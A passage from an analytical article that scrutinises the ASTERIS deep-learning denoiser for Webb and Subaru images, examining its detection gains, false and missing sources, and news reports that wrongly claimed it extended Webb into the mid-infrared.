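The check measures completeness but not purity, because Guo and colleagues report how many detections matched the deep image but not how many failed to match. The eight exposures are also among the 168, so the "true" image shares a little of their noise. The noise in the two stacks has a correlation of √(8/168), or about 0.22, which slightly raises the chance that a noise peak in the short stack has a match in the deep one. Both methods benefit, so this should hardly affect the comparison between them.

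The team kept the GLIMPSE F115W exposures from the test detectors out of the training set, but the network had trained on exposures of the same area through F150W and F200W, which show many of the same galaxies at slightly longer wavelengths. If it had memorised some of those galaxies, it might recover them more easily. Memorisation of such faint detail seems unlikely after ten passes through a large and constantly reshuffled set, but a test on an entirely new field would rule it out. The team did run ASTERIS on such a field, from programme 4111, and it also brought out additional faint sources there. However, that programme has just eight exposures in most filters, so it provides no much deeper image to check those sources against.

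### Running it on all 168 exposures

The team then ran ASTERIS on the full 39 hours of data, split into eight groups of 21 exposures. Source Extractor found 229 sources in the result, about 36% more than in the ordinary co-addition of the same data.

Nobody can yet say how many of the additional sources are real. The eight-exposure results were checked against the 168-exposure image, but no deeper image exists for checking the sources found here. Making one that is one magnitude deeper by ordinary co-addition would take about 250 hours in this filter alone. A faster check would be to split the 168 exposures in half, run ASTERIS on each half, and see which of the extra sources appear in both, since random noise would rarely produce the same false source twice. Guo and colleagues do not report such a test.

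The rise from 168 to 229 sources is also smaller than a gain of one full magnitude would suggest. If the number of sources still doubled with each magnitude, it would correspond to a gain of only about 0.4 magnitude. Galaxy counts may rise more slowly beyond the limit of the deep image, and in a crowded field brighter neighbours increasingly obscure the faintest galaxies. Grouping the exposures also makes more pixels bypass the network, which could reduce the gain. The planted-source test measured ASTERIS on eight single exposures, so its result may not apply to the deepest stacks, where astronomers would most like to use it.

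### Faint structure in galaxies

Counting sources does not measure how well a method recovers the shape of a faint galaxy. For that, Guo and colleagues used the structural similarity index, or SSIM, a common measure of how closely two pictures agree. It compares an image x with a reference y by their average brightness, their contrast and the pattern of light and dark:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

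μ is the mean of each image, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images, which is large when they are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

The reference was again the 168-exposure image. For the arms of a spiral galaxy in F090W, the eight-exposure co-addition scored 0.37 and ASTERIS scored 0.67. For a gravitationally lensed arc (the stretched image of a distant galaxy behind the cluster) in F115W, the co-addition scored 0.59 and ASTERIS scored 0.81. The team found similar improvements for a group of faint, diffuse galaxies in F444W.

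SSIM has no direct translation into magnitudes, but a simple case gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that an image has the same average brightness as the reference and differs from it only by independent noise. Write S² for the variance of the true structure and N² for that of the noise, and ignore the constants. The formula then reduces to

SSIM = 2S² / (2S² + N²).

A score of 0.37 corresponds to a noise variance 3.4 times that of the structure, and a score of 0.67 to one about equal to it. By this calculation, ASTERIS would have cut the noise variance by a factor of 3.5 in the spiral arms and 3.0 in the arc. Co-addition would need 3 to 3.5 times as many exposures to match this, equivalent to a gain of 0.6 to 0.7 magnitude.

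The calculation is only approximate because a denoiser's errors depend on the structure. The denoiser tends to dim and smooth the faintest parts. The scores also come from a few chosen examples, not an average over many galaxies. They suggest that ASTERIS helps with extended light as well as point sources, though perhaps by somewhat less than a magnitude.

### How much could any method gain?

For a point source in independent noise, there is a limit to what any method can achieve. Let pᵢ be the fraction of the source's light that falls on pixel i, F its total flux and dᵢ the measured value of the pixel, which has a random error of size σ. An astronomer can estimate the source's strength by adding up the pixels with weights wᵢ. The S/N of that sum is

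S/N = F Σ wᵢpᵢ / (σ √Σ wᵢ²).

It is highest when the weights follow the PSF, wᵢ = pᵢ, so that bright central pixels count for more than faint outer ones. This weighted sum is called a matched filter, and its S/N is

S/N = (F/σ) √Σ pᵢ².

No other linear method can do better. If the noise follows a bell curve, no non-linear method can either, including a neural network. The logarithm of the odds that a pattern of pixels contains a source of flux F, as opposed to noise alone, is

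log(prior odds) + (F/σ²) Σ pᵢdᵢ − (F²/2σ²) Σ pᵢ².

The data enter only through Σ pᵢdᵢ, the output of the matched filter. The prior odds reflect how common such sources are. A network can learn them from its training images, but they are the same everywhere in an empty patch where sources are planted at random. An astronomer can use them to set the threshold, but moving the threshold only trades completeness against purity.

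In the planted-source test, then, learned expectations could help mainly by providing knowledge of what a point source looks like, which a matched filter already uses in full. Any gain ASTERIS made over a matched filter must have come from noise that breaks the filter's assumptions, either by being correlated or by containing outliers.

### Correlated noise

The paper's abstract emphasises correlated noise as an explanation. STScI, which operates Webb, includes striping in NIRCam images in its *Known issues with JWST data high level summary*.

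But a network would have to remove most of the noise to gain a whole magnitude by predicting and subtracting such patterns. Suppose a fraction q of the noise variance in a measurement is predictable and the network removes all of it. The S/N then rises by a factor of 1/√(1 − q). A gain of one magnitude requires a factor of 2.512, so q = 0.84, and only 16% of the variance could come from unpredictable sources such as the random scatter in photons from the sky. That is hard to reconcile with the JADES team's finding that background noise dominates most of its exposures, especially since Guo and colleagues had already subtracted the stripes amplifier by amplifier.

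A smaller contribution is quite possible, because the gain from removing correlated noise depends on how the astronomer measures the source. In a measuring circle of 38 pixels, an average correlation of 5% between pixels increases the error by a factor of 1.7, as calculated earlier, so removing the shared part completely would gain almost 0.6 magnitude. But a matched filter relies mostly on a few central pixels, where weak correlations add up to much less. Over four pixels, removing the same 5% correlation would gain only about 0.08 magnitude.

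### The choice of baseline

A circle with a radius of 0.14 arcseconds is a poor way to detect a point source in F115W. The PSF the team used has a core only 0.036 arcseconds wide at half its height, which is less than one pixel. The circle collects about 80% of the light but also includes the noise from 38 pixels, so its S/N is 0.8/√38, or 0.13, times F/σ, where F is the source's total flux and σ is the noise per pixel.

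A simple model shows how much a matched filter could improve on this. Suppose that half of a source's light lies in a bell-shaped core of the stated width and another 30% is spread evenly over the circle. The matched filter then reaches 0.35 F/σ for a source centred on a pixel and 0.27 F/σ for one at the corner where four pixels meet. These values are 2.0 to 2.7 times the circle's value, a gain of 0.8 to 1.1 magnitudes from knowledge of the PSF alone. Correlated pixels in a real image would change the figures somewhat, but a method could still gain a full magnitude of depth, as measured in circles like these, without removing any noise that a simple filter would leave.

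The headline gain comes from counting detections rather than from circles, but the detection rule also puts the co-added image at a disadvantage. In the same model, a centred source that a matched filter would measure at 5σ raises only five pixels more than 0.5σ above the background. Detection requires a group of eight, so noise must push at least three neighbouring pixels over the threshold. Those noise pixels can also shift the group's measured centre, and a shift of more than one pixel counts as both a missed source and a false detection. Both effects are smaller in a denoised image, because the faint outskirts of a source stand out more clearly against a smoother background.

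Source Extractor can reduce the problem by smoothing an image before searching for sources, and many astronomers use it that way. Guo and colleagues do not list a smoothing filter among their settings. If they used one, the handicap was smaller than the model implies.

### What Gaussian smoothing adds

Gaussian smoothing is a useful comparison here because its bell-shaped kernel is a rough matched filter. In the model above, the team's one-pixel kernel reaches a little over three quarters of the matched filter's S/N and exceeds the measuring circle's S/N by the equivalent of 0.5 to 0.8 magnitude. ASTERIS still recovered more planted sources than the smoothed image did. Taken at face value, this means that blurring alone does not explain its advantage.

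The search settings weaken that conclusion too. Smoothing merges random fluctuations into blobs several pixels wide, and many of these will have eight touching pixels above the 0.5σ threshold. A smoothed image therefore needs a much higher threshold than an unsmoothed one, and searching it at the shared setting will produce many false sources. The team also tried only one kernel width, and its comparisons in magnitudes are with co-addition and Noise2Noise, not with the smoothed image. The test shows that ASTERIS beats one smoothed image searched in one way, but not by how much it would beat a matched filter with a well-chosen threshold.

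Because smoothing lowers resolution, a smoothed image is poorly suited to measuring the shapes of galaxies or to studying crowded fields. The loss matters less for isolated sources, since an astronomer can find them on the smoothed image and then measure them on the original.

The Noise2Noise result, however, suggests that knowledge of the PSF is not enough to gain most of a magnitude. That network could also learn the shape of a point source, and it worked on the average of the same eight exposures, but it improved the 90% completeness limit by only 0.1 magnitude. One explanation for the difference is that separate exposures contain more useful information than theory predicts for well-behaved noise. Another is that part of the difference comes from the 3σ split or the combined loss.

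Running a matched filter on the same 2,000 backgrounds, with each method's threshold set to give 90% purity, would largely settle the question. The team has published its code, trained networks and demonstration data, so other astronomers could run this test. Given the size of the PSF effect, the test would probably show that ASTERIS has an advantage of well below a magnitude for isolated point sources. A trained network may keep more of its advantage on faint galaxies in crowded fields, which are harder for a matched filter because their shapes vary and light from their neighbours overlaps with their own.

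## Could the network invent galaxies or erase them?

A denoising network can turn a chance peak in the noise into something that looks like a galaxy, or it can smooth a real galaxy away. Guo and colleagues warn that self-supervised denoisers can add artefacts and miss real sources even when the image looks clean. Tsinghua University's announcement describes over-smoothing as a common fault of AI image enhancement that can erase the dimmest signals or distort the shapes of objects.

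The team ran into this problem with an early version of the algorithm. According to *凌晨2点，在清华实验室，人类能看见的宇宙悄悄变远了* (2026), a feature by the Chinese science outlet Guokr on NetEase (网易), that version learned within weeks to produce clean, attractive images, but they contained no additional stars. Zheng Cai, the astronomer among the corresponding authors, told Yuduo Guo that the algorithm was wrong and useless, and the two scrapped the design.

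### An average or a guess

Many AI image generators pick one plausible picture at random from all those that fit the data. ASTERIS is trained to output something close to the average of those pictures, so it makes different errors.

In the earlier example, one in five faint bumps in the data is a real source of brightness 10, and the rest are noise. Given 100 of these bumps, an ideal averaging network assigns each a brightness of 2. An ideal sampling model shows about 20 at full brightness and leaves the other 80 blank. The data don't reveal which bumps are real, so on average only four of the galaxies it shows exist, and it misses 16 real ones. Its expected squared error per bump is 32, twice that of the averaging network.

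The average is also easier to interpret because doubtful sources look dim in it. A single sampled picture doesn't show which sources are doubtful, but an astronomer could draw many samples and count how often each galaxy appears.

Averaging does not prevent false sources. Of the 100 dim spots in the example, 80 are noise, and all 80 enter the catalogue if the detection threshold is below 2. The output also depends on how common sources were in the training images. If only one spot in 20 is real in an emptier field, the correct output is 0.5, but a network that learned a proportion of one in five will still produce 2. Part of the training data for ASTERIS came from GLIMPSE, which shows a crowded galaxy cluster, so the network may make noise peaks slightly too bright in emptier fields.

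The absolute-error part of the training favours the median, which could in principle make the network present every probability as a certainty. With clean targets, the median would be 0 for any bump that is probably noise and 10 for any that is probably real. Noisy targets largely prevent this, since the median and the mean nearly coincide for faint sources in single exposures.

### Shape, brightness and order

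Guo and colleagues checked whether ASTERIS distorts sources by extracting the point spread function from each method's images and averaging it in rings around the centre. They compared the resulting profiles with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and gives the probability, p, of a gap at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution. The test found no significant difference between ASTERIS and co-addition (p = 0.9). For Noise2Noise, p was below 0.05, which the team interprets as a loss of resolution.

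This is good evidence that ASTERIS preserves the shapes of clearly visible stars, but weaker evidence for the faintest sources. PSFEx, the program the team used, normally builds its profile from sources well above the noise. The central pixels of such sources tend to exceed 3σ in single exposures and therefore bypass the network, so some of the agreement with co-addition would occur whatever the network did. Stacking the thousands of planted sources near magnitude 31 would test the network's effect on the PSF more directly.

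To check brightness, the team measured the light at the known position of each planted source. It found no systematic error, which is a little surprising because a network that outputs averages should dim uncertain sources. The measurements of faint sources also scattered slightly less than in the co-added images.

One explanation is that most of the sources were bright enough to leave little uncertainty. Another is that comparing magnitudes can hide some of the dimming, because a source has no magnitude and drops out of the comparison when noise makes its measured flux negative. For a source whose true flux equals the random error, this happens in about one measurement in six, and the remaining measurements are too bright on average. A comparison of fluxes would include every source.

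The team also tested whether the order of the exposures affects the output, which it could because the network's convolutions combine neighbouring exposures. They reordered the exposures in both the planted-source test and real F090W images of two fields, one of them crowded, and concluded that the output was robust. This rules out artefacts that depend on the order. But reordering does little to expose false sources created from noise peaks, because the peaks are the same in every order, and one that becomes a false source in one order will probably do so in the others.

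### Copies of the same exposure

The network failed most clearly when the team gave it copies of the same exposure. Eight copies of one exposure produced many false sources in a crowded GLIMPSE field. Four different exposures, each used twice, still produced many, while eight independent exposures gave a high-purity result.

ASTERIS relies on noise being different in every exposure. Suppose a pixel is 2σ above the background in all eight inputs. If the exposures are independent, their average has an error of only σ/√8, so the pixel stands 5.7σ above the background. Noise alone would produce such a pixel about once in 130 million, so keeping the signal is justified. But if the inputs are copies of one exposure, averaging them doesn't reduce the noise, and the pixel is still only 2σ above the background, which happens by chance in about one pixel in 44.

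More generally, if each exposure appears c times, the eight inputs contain only 8/c independent measurements. The true error of their average is

σ / √(8/c) = √c × σ/√8,

so every noise peak seems √c times as significant as it is. With two copies of each exposure, a 3.5σ peak looks like a 5σ detection. Such peaks are about 700 times as common as true 5σ peaks, which explains why even one duplication did so much damage.

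Ordinary observations can have a milder form of this problem. If the errors in eight exposures have an average correlation of one-seventh, a peak appears more significant than it is by the same factor of √2. Observing programmes with less dithering than the training fields may therefore produce more false sources than the published tests suggest. The Webb version of the network also produced some false sources when the team applied it to images from the Subaru telescope, which have different noise.

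### What 5σ means after denoising

In a co-added image, σ can be used to estimate how often noise will look like a source. If the errors follow a bell curve, noise at an empty position exceeds 5σ about once in 3.5 million cases. This estimate no longer holds after denoising, because the network suppresses small fluctuations more strongly than large ones.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each position in an image is either empty or contains a source of brightness A = 5, measured in units of the original noise, and that the fraction containing a source is π = 1/1,000. For a measured value d, the average true brightness is

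m(d) = A / (1 + [(1 − π)/π] exp(A²/2 − Ad)).

A network that outputs this average reduces a measured value of 2 to 0.0004, because such values are almost always noise. It reduces 3.9 to about 2.6 and leaves 5 nearly unchanged at 4.98. Across the empty positions, the scatter falls from 1 to about 0.033.

An astronomer who sets a threshold at five times this new scatter will accept anything above 0.165. In the original data, that corresponds to a peak of only 3.2σ, which noise produces at about one in 1,500 empty positions. The "5σ" catalogue would therefore contain more than 2,000 times as many false sources as a true 5σ threshold would allow. Real sources would also look far more convincing, as one with an original S/N of 5 would now have an S/N of about 130 on average.

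Although the S/N rises 26-fold, this denoising adds no information and makes no source easier to distinguish from noise. A larger d always gives a larger m, so the candidates keep the same ranking, and any threshold on the denoised values selects the same sources as some threshold on the original values.

ASTERIS reduces the scatter much less than this model does, and also uses information from surrounding pixels and separate exposures. Its 5σ depths in the JADES Origins Field range from magnitude 30.9 to 31.6 across the filters, compared with 30.3 to 30.8 in earlier work. Some of the difference probably comes from noise the network really removed, but the depths alone are not enough to tell how much.

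The team's method of measuring σ adds to the difficulty. It placed 10,000 circles with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds on empty sky, after masking everything that Source Extractor had detected. This common practice also masks any noise peak that was detected as a false source. The remaining scatter gives a reasonable estimate of how many strong peaks to expect in a co-added image, but not in a denoised one, because there the strong peaks no longer follow the same distribution as the small fluctuations.

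Purity therefore needs a direct test. The planted-source experiment is one, but it covered only parts of the GLIMPSE field. For the JADES Origins Field, the team could reverse the sign of every exposure around the sky level, then rerun ASTERIS and the search. Real galaxies would become dips, so almost everything the search found would be false. Random sky noise is roughly symmetric, so it would produce about as many false sources as before. Guo and colleagues do not report such a test. It would miss leftover cosmic-ray hits, which are always bright and would also become dips, so the planted-source experiment would still be needed.

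### Searching a field used for training

Guo and colleagues write that they excluded all test data from training. That exclusion covers the performance tests but not the later search for distant galaxies. Their list of training data includes 12 of the 14 filters in the JADES Origins Field, with no detectors held back. The other two filters, F200W and F356W, have only 12 exposures each, and a training example needs 16.

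The danger is that the network memorised noise in this field. If a network could recognise a patch of sky and always trained on the same eight target exposures, it could reduce its training error by reproducing their average, which still has an error of σ/√8, or 0.35σ, where σ is the noise in a single exposure. ASTERIS redraws its exposures before every pass, so the best answer it could memorise is roughly the average of all N available exposures, with an error of σ/√N. That is 0.20σ for the 24 exposures in F115W and 0.13σ for the 60 in F182M.

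Resampling thus reduces the noise that the network could memorise, but the noise of the ordinary co-added image remains. In the worst case, ASTERIS would keep some of that image's noise peaks while smoothing the sky around them, which would make the peaks seem more significant.

The network is unlikely to have memorised much of its training data. The 60,000 training pairs cover up to a billion pixel positions, far too many to store accurately in ten passes unless the network is very large, and random rotations and flips make each patch harder to recognise. The search also required candidates to appear in several filters. The network was not trained on F356W images of the field, and noise is largely independent between filters, so a noise peak memorised from F277W would rarely have a counterpart in F356W.

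The team could test for memorisation by retraining ASTERIS without the two programmes that cover the field and repeating the search. Retraining both Webb networks would take a little over two days of computing. If nearly all the candidates reappeared, memorisation would no longer be a serious concern.

### Looking for missing sources

Erased galaxies are harder to notice than invented ones because they leave nothing to inspect. In the crowded-field test, co-addition recovered 50 sources and ASTERIS recovered 93. Guo and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 were among the 93, which would have shown how many sources the network had erased or blended with their neighbours.

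The search of the JADES Origins Field provides some reassurance. ASTERIS recovered every distant galaxy there that earlier astronomers had confirmed with a spectrum, and every candidate that more than one earlier study had identified. Judging from the team's approximate figures, it did not recover every candidate from a single study. The team found 162 candidates, about three times the earlier number, and reports that 75% of them are new. That implies about 54 earlier candidates, of which about 40 are on the new list, so perhaps a dozen are missing. The network may have erased some of them, but clearer images could also have shown that they are nearby galaxies, and small changes in measured brightness can move a source across a selection limit.

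Erasing light can create a false discovery in a search for distant galaxies. Astronomers identify a very distant galaxy partly by its absence from the shorter-wavelength filters. If the network removed a nearby galaxy's faint short-wavelength light but kept its brighter long-wavelength light, the galaxy could be mistaken for a distant one. Researchers could measure how often this happens by adding artificial nearby galaxies to the exposures in all 14 filters and running the whole search.

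The team added artificial galaxies to estimate how many distant ones its search missed. The supplement describes adding them to cutouts from the finished mosaics and repeating the detection and measurement steps, but it does not mention running ASTERIS on them. If the team added them after denoising, the estimate includes galaxies lost through overlap or selection but not any that ASTERIS erased. A complete estimate would require adding the artificial galaxies to the individual exposures before denoising, as in the GLIMPSE test.

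### Outside views and other denoisers

The tests described so far are the team's own. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quotes an unnamed reviewer who called the research "a very relevant piece of work" that could have an important impact across astronomy, but the quoted comment does not address false or missing sources.

Writing about astrophotography in *The Inverse Problem*, Raupach (2026) is more sceptical of image restoration in general. He argues that infinitely many original scenes could have produced the same blurred, noisy image, and that software can choose among them only by using prior knowledge, such as that stars are sparse points of light. He also states that no calculation can add exposure time.

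A network cannot recover photons that the telescope never collected. But ordinary co-addition does not extract all the information from the photons that did arrive, as the matched filter shows, so a network can improve on it without inventing sources. Comparing ASTERIS with a longer exposure is therefore reasonable as a measure of how many sources it detects, but misleading if it suggests that each detection is as well supported as it would be by a longer observation.

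Other self-supervised denoisers have related risks, which depend on the source of their training pairs. Neighbor2Neighbor trains on neighbouring pixels. In resampled Webb images, these pixels share some of their noise, so the network can learn to preserve small noise blobs as if they were sources. The method that Liu and colleagues applied to Hubble images also needs only a single image, so it cannot check whether a faint spot reappears in a second exposure. ASTERIS can compare exposures, which removes many errors that differ between them.

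## Did ASTERIS extend Webb into the mid-infrared?

ASTERIS did not extend Webb into the mid-infrared. Webb has observed out to about 28 micrometres since it began scientific work in 2022, so 5 micrometres was already well within its range. Every Webb image that Guo and colleagues processed came from NIRCam, and they describe these data as near-infrared. The mid-infrared claim comes from news reports, which probably misread a statement about the wavelengths at which the software works as a claim that it extends the telescope's range.

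### Why denoising adds no wavelengths

Each NIRCam filter passes a limited band of light, and the detector behind it registers the photons that get through. In an exposure of length t, the average number registered from a source is

N = A t ∫ f(λ) T(λ) dλ,

where f(λ) is the rate at which the source's photons arrive per unit of area and wavelength, A is the telescope's collecting area, and T(λ) is the fraction of photons at wavelength λ that survive the mirrors and filter and produce a signal in the detector.

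At 10 micrometres, T(λ) is practically zero for every NIRCam filter. If two galaxies look identical below 5 micrometres, but one is a hundred times brighter at 10 because it contains warm dust, NIRCam records the same counts for both, apart from random errors. No program that uses only those counts can tell the two galaxies apart.

ASTERIS takes exposures from one filter at a time and returns an image in the same filter, so it doesn't extend Webb's near-infrared images into the mid-infrared. A different kind of network could learn from pairs of NIRCam and MIRI images to predict how a galaxy would look at 10 micrometres, but its predictions would be guesses based on other galaxies of similar appearance. If two galaxies looked the same to NIRCam but differed at 10 micrometres, the network would get at least one of them wrong.

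CGTN compares the gain in depth to enlarging Webb's mirror from about 6 metres to nearly 10. The arithmetic is reasonable. A wider mirror collects more light and focuses it into a smaller spot, which contains less background, so the S/N of a faint point source grows with the square of the diameter. Raising S/N by a factor of 2.512 therefore requires a mirror √2.512, or 1.58, times as wide, which is about 9.5 metres. But a 10-metre Webb with the same cameras would still cover the same wavelengths.

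Greater depth can let astronomers measure a particular galaxy over a wider range of wavelengths. If a galaxy is visible at 3.6 micrometres but lost in the noise at 4.8, denoising may reveal it at 4.8 too, adding a useful point to its spectrum. That may be the most generous reading of "extends observational coverage", the phrase in the Xinhua report carried by The Star, but the telescope was already recording light at 4.8 micrometres.

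### How the claim arose

Xinhua's English report attributes the extended coverage, from 500 nanometres to 5 micrometres, to the study. A day later CGTN, drawing partly on Xinhua, used stronger wording, saying the team had demonstrated that the model "extended the telescope's observation range". A version from the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News, *New Chinese AI model captures deepest ever views of the universe*, goes further, describing the telescope's reach as expanded "into the mid-infrared range". It omits the figure of 5 micrometres, from which an informed reader could have inferred that the light came from the near-infrared camera.

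In a Chinese-language report, the same two wavelengths instead describe the range over which ASTERIS has been used. Deng (2026), in *最暗弱深空星系图绘制成功*, reported for the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that the model can move easily between observing platforms and wavebands, and that the team had applied it to both Webb and the Subaru telescope, over wavelengths from about 500 nanometres to 5 micrometres. This statement does not imply that either telescope gained any wavelengths.

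A small change in grammar would explain the difference. In Deng's sentence, the subject of the verb 延伸 ("to extend") is the range of wavelengths, which extends from one value to another. In the English reports, the subject is the technique, which extends the coverage. Deng's article appeared three days after Xinhua's, so it can't have been the original, but the two share so many details that they probably drew on the same material from the university.

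Tsinghua's own publications are inconsistent on this point. Tsinghua University's astronomy department made no claim about wavelengths in its announcement of 20 February and mentioned only that ASTERIS also works on Subaru data. BNRist's *北京信息科学与技术国家研究中心简报* (2026), the newsletter of a national research centre that Qionghai Dai directs, covers the gain in depth and the number of new galaxy candidates but also makes no claim about wavelengths. Tsinghua University's *Science 2026* (2026), posted on an automation department website on 26 February, does contain the Xinhua sentence almost word for word. However, it is a copy of the news report, so it isn't independent confirmation from the inventors' own department.

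### What the data cover

Guo and colleagues list 20 NIRCam filters in their training and test data, ranging from F070W, centred at 0.70 micrometres, to F480M, centred at 4.8 micrometres.

The figure of 5 micrometres is a fair rounding, since F444W and F480M both pass light up to about that wavelength. The figure of 500 nanometres is harder to explain. F070W lies at the deep-red end of visible light, while 500 nanometres is blue-green. Webb is poorly suited to observing blue-green light because its gold-coated mirrors absorb much of it. The Subaru data don't explain the figure either, since they come from three filters between 2.08 and 2.17 micrometres. The team aligned some of its Webb exposures using catalogue positions from the DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys, which observe in visible light, but it did not denoise the surveys' images.

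Whether 5 micrometres counts as mid-infrared depends on the definition. Astronomers often put the boundary near 5 micrometres, partly because detectors and observing methods change there, and the division between Webb's instruments falls there too. An international optics standard, ISO 20473, starts the mid-infrared at 3 micrometres. By that standard, eight of the 20 filters, from F335M to F480M, are mid-infrared, and the reports used the term correctly.

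They were still wrong that ASTERIS extended Webb into the mid-infrared. Under the first definition, ASTERIS has not processed any mid-infrared images from Webb. Under the second, it has, but NIRCam had already taken those images without ASTERIS's help.

### How well it works near 5 micrometres

There is less evidence that ASTERIS works at the long end of NIRCam's range than at the short end. The main reported gain of 1.0 magnitude comes from F115W images, and Guo and colleagues report no planted-source test for the separate network that handles wavelengths above 2.5 micrometres.

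The two results may well differ. Diffraction spreads a point source over an angle proportional to the wavelength, so its light covers about 15 times as much area in F444W as in F115W. Fewer of its pixels stand out individually, so more of them have to be combined to detect it. The detectors also have different noise. ASTERIS could do better or worse in F444W, and repeating the planted-source test there would show which. GLIMPSE also took 168 exposures through that filter, so the team already has the data.

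So far, the evidence at long wavelengths consists of examples. The team ran ASTERIS on eight F444W exposures of a group of faint, diffuse galaxies and compared the brightness along a line through the group with that in the 168-exposure image. ASTERIS matched the deep image more closely than co-addition did. The test images came from one of NIRCam's two long-wavelength detectors, and the network's F444W training images all came from the other. But the network had also trained on images of the same part of the sky taken through F410M and F480M, in which the galaxies would look much the same.

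The F480M images come from programme 4111, which was reserved for testing and observed the galaxy cluster Abell 2744. Guo and colleagues made a colour picture with F480M as red, F300M as green and F090W as blue, and ASTERIS brought out faint sources that were hard to see after co-addition. The eight F480M exposures lasted about 510 seconds each, compared with about 840 seconds for the GLIMPSE F480M exposures used to train the network. ASTERIS therefore worked on a new field with shorter exposures, although the team had no deeper image to confirm the extra sources.

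### The Subaru test

Guo and colleagues have direct evidence about using ASTERIS on another instrument, which is a separate matter from extending an instrument's range. They used images from MOIRCS, the near-infrared camera on Subaru, a telescope with an 8.2-metre mirror on Mauna Kea in Hawaii. The images were taken through the Ks filter at 2.15 micrometres.

Faint sources are harder to detect from the ground. At this wavelength, the atmosphere's glow adds far more background than Webb records, and turbulence blurred the stars to about 0.7 arcseconds, about ten times Webb's diffraction limit.

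The team first gave the network trained on Webb images eight Subaru exposures of 3 seconds each. It reduced the noise but also created several false sources. The team then trained a new network on Subaru images from 2017 and 2024 and tested it on images from February 2025. The new network recovered faint sources with few false ones. (The caption of the relevant supplementary figure attributes both results to the Webb-trained network, but this is evidently a slip, since the figure compares the two networks.)

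The team decided which sources were real using a co-added image of the same field with a total exposure of 2,088 seconds, 87 times the 24 seconds given to ASTERIS. If the noise fell with the square root of the time, the long exposure reached about 2.4 magnitudes deeper, more than enough to check sources near the limit of the short one. The test is limited because it covers a single group of faint sources. Guo and colleagues give no completeness or purity for Subaru, so it is unknown whether the gain there is close to a magnitude.

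The first network failed even though its Webb training data included F210M images, taken at 2.1 micrometres, almost the same wavelength as Ks. The sky, the blurring and the detector were different. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to the sky and the blurring, and recommend training a new network for each instrument.

ASTERIS's training method has worked on two telescopes, but a network trained on one did not work reliably on the other, so each new instrument will need its own training data and tests. This limits the claim, made in Tsinghua University's announcement and most of the news reports, that ASTERIS could become a universal platform for telescope data.

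### What MIRI would require

A version of ASTERIS for MIRI would be useful. The light of very distant galaxies is stretched so much that NIRCam records only their ultraviolet and, at most, some of their blue light. Many galaxies have a step in their spectrum at an emitted wavelength of 0.4 micrometres, called the Balmer break, which helps astronomers estimate the age of the stars. Beyond a redshift of about 11.5, the break moves past 5 micrometres, which is outside NIRCam's range but within MIRI's. Guo and colleagues cite a MIRI observation by Helton, Rieke and colleagues (2025), who detected a galaxy beyond redshift 14 at 7.7 micrometres, in light that the galaxy emitted at about 0.5 micrometres.

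MIRI images are also much shallower than NIRCam's. The MIRI Deep Imaging Survey (MIDIS) observed the Hubble Ultra Deep Field at 5.6 micrometres for about 41 hours, slightly more time than GLIMPSE spent in F115W. MIDIS reached a depth between magnitudes 28 and 29, while the deepest NIRCam fields reach beyond 30. Going one magnitude deeper at 5.6 micrometres would take about 260 hours in total.

The published networks, however, are only for NIRCam and MOIRCS, and the Subaru test suggests that the NIRCam ones would be unreliable on MIRI data. NIRCam's detectors are made of mercury cadmium telluride, while MIRI's are made of arsenic-doped silicon, which responds to longer wavelengths and has different noise patterns. A new network would have to learn those patterns from MIRI exposures.

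The background would be a greater obstacle. Dust near the Earth's orbit is at around 260 kelvin, so it glows most strongly near 11 micrometres, in the middle of MIRI's range. At longer wavelengths, most of the background comes from the telescope's own heat, which hardly affects NIRCam.

A bright background not only increases the random scatter of photons but also magnifies any error in the flat field, the map astronomers use to correct for differences in sensitivity between pixels. If a pixel collects B background photons, their random scatter is √B, while a flat-field error of a fraction ε shifts the result by εB. The two are equal when

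B = 1/ε².

A flat-field error of 0.1% equals the random scatter in the photon count at a million photons. If the background becomes ten times brighter, the scatter grows by a factor of 3.2, but the flat-field error grows tenfold. The network learns to keep any error that its inputs and targets share, so MIRI data would need generous dithering and careful background subtraction before ASTERIS could be of much use.

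The broader PSF should be less of a problem. Diffraction spreads a point source over about 0.18 arcseconds at 5.6 micrometres and about 0.67 at 21 micrometres. The larger figure is close to the blurring in the Subaru images, on which the Subaru network still worked. But a source spread over several pixels is easier to find with a matched filter or simple smoothing, since slight blurring does little harm to the image's resolution. A fair test on MIRI would have to compare ASTERIS with these simpler methods, because they might provide much of the gain.

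Training data would also be scarcer. MIDIS observed for long enough to supply the 16 exposures that each example needs, but MIRI's imaging field covers only about 2.3 square arcminutes, a quarter of the area of the JADES Origins Field. At 0.11 arcseconds per pixel, one MIRI field holds about 42 separate patches of the size that ASTERIS trains on, compared with about 1,250 per filter in the JADES Origins Field on the finer grid that Guo and colleagues used. Overlapping patches and random rotations would provide more training examples but no new sky, and a network trained on one small field could memorise it. The team would need to pool several MIRI fields, keep at least one out of training, and add artificial sources to the held-out exposures to measure how many the network recovers and how many false detections it produces.

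## Are these the deepest images of space yet made?

The record claim concerns the JADES Origins Field (JOF), where Guo and colleagues searched for distant galaxies. Tsinghua University announced that ASTERIS had let scientists map the most profound "Extreme Deep Field" in human history, and CGTN wrote of "the deepest views of space". Guo and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they call the JOF "one of the deepest JWST imaging datasets" and claim only that ASTERIS reaches fainter sources there than earlier work did.

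The images have a good claim to the record for the faintest apparent magnitude in a single near-infrared filter. They do not have the longest exposure, and other Webb images show galaxies that are intrinsically much fainter.

### The field and its depth

The JOF began as a by-product in 2022, when NIRCam photographed a patch of sky about 8 arcminutes from the Hubble Ultra Deep Field while Webb's near-infrared spectrograph observed galaxies in the Ultra Deep Field itself. *The JADES Origins Field* (Eisenstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for a second campaign to return to the same patch a year later and add long exposures through six medium-width filters. The combined data cover 9.08 square arcminutes in 14 filters, seven wide and seven medium, from F090W to F444W.

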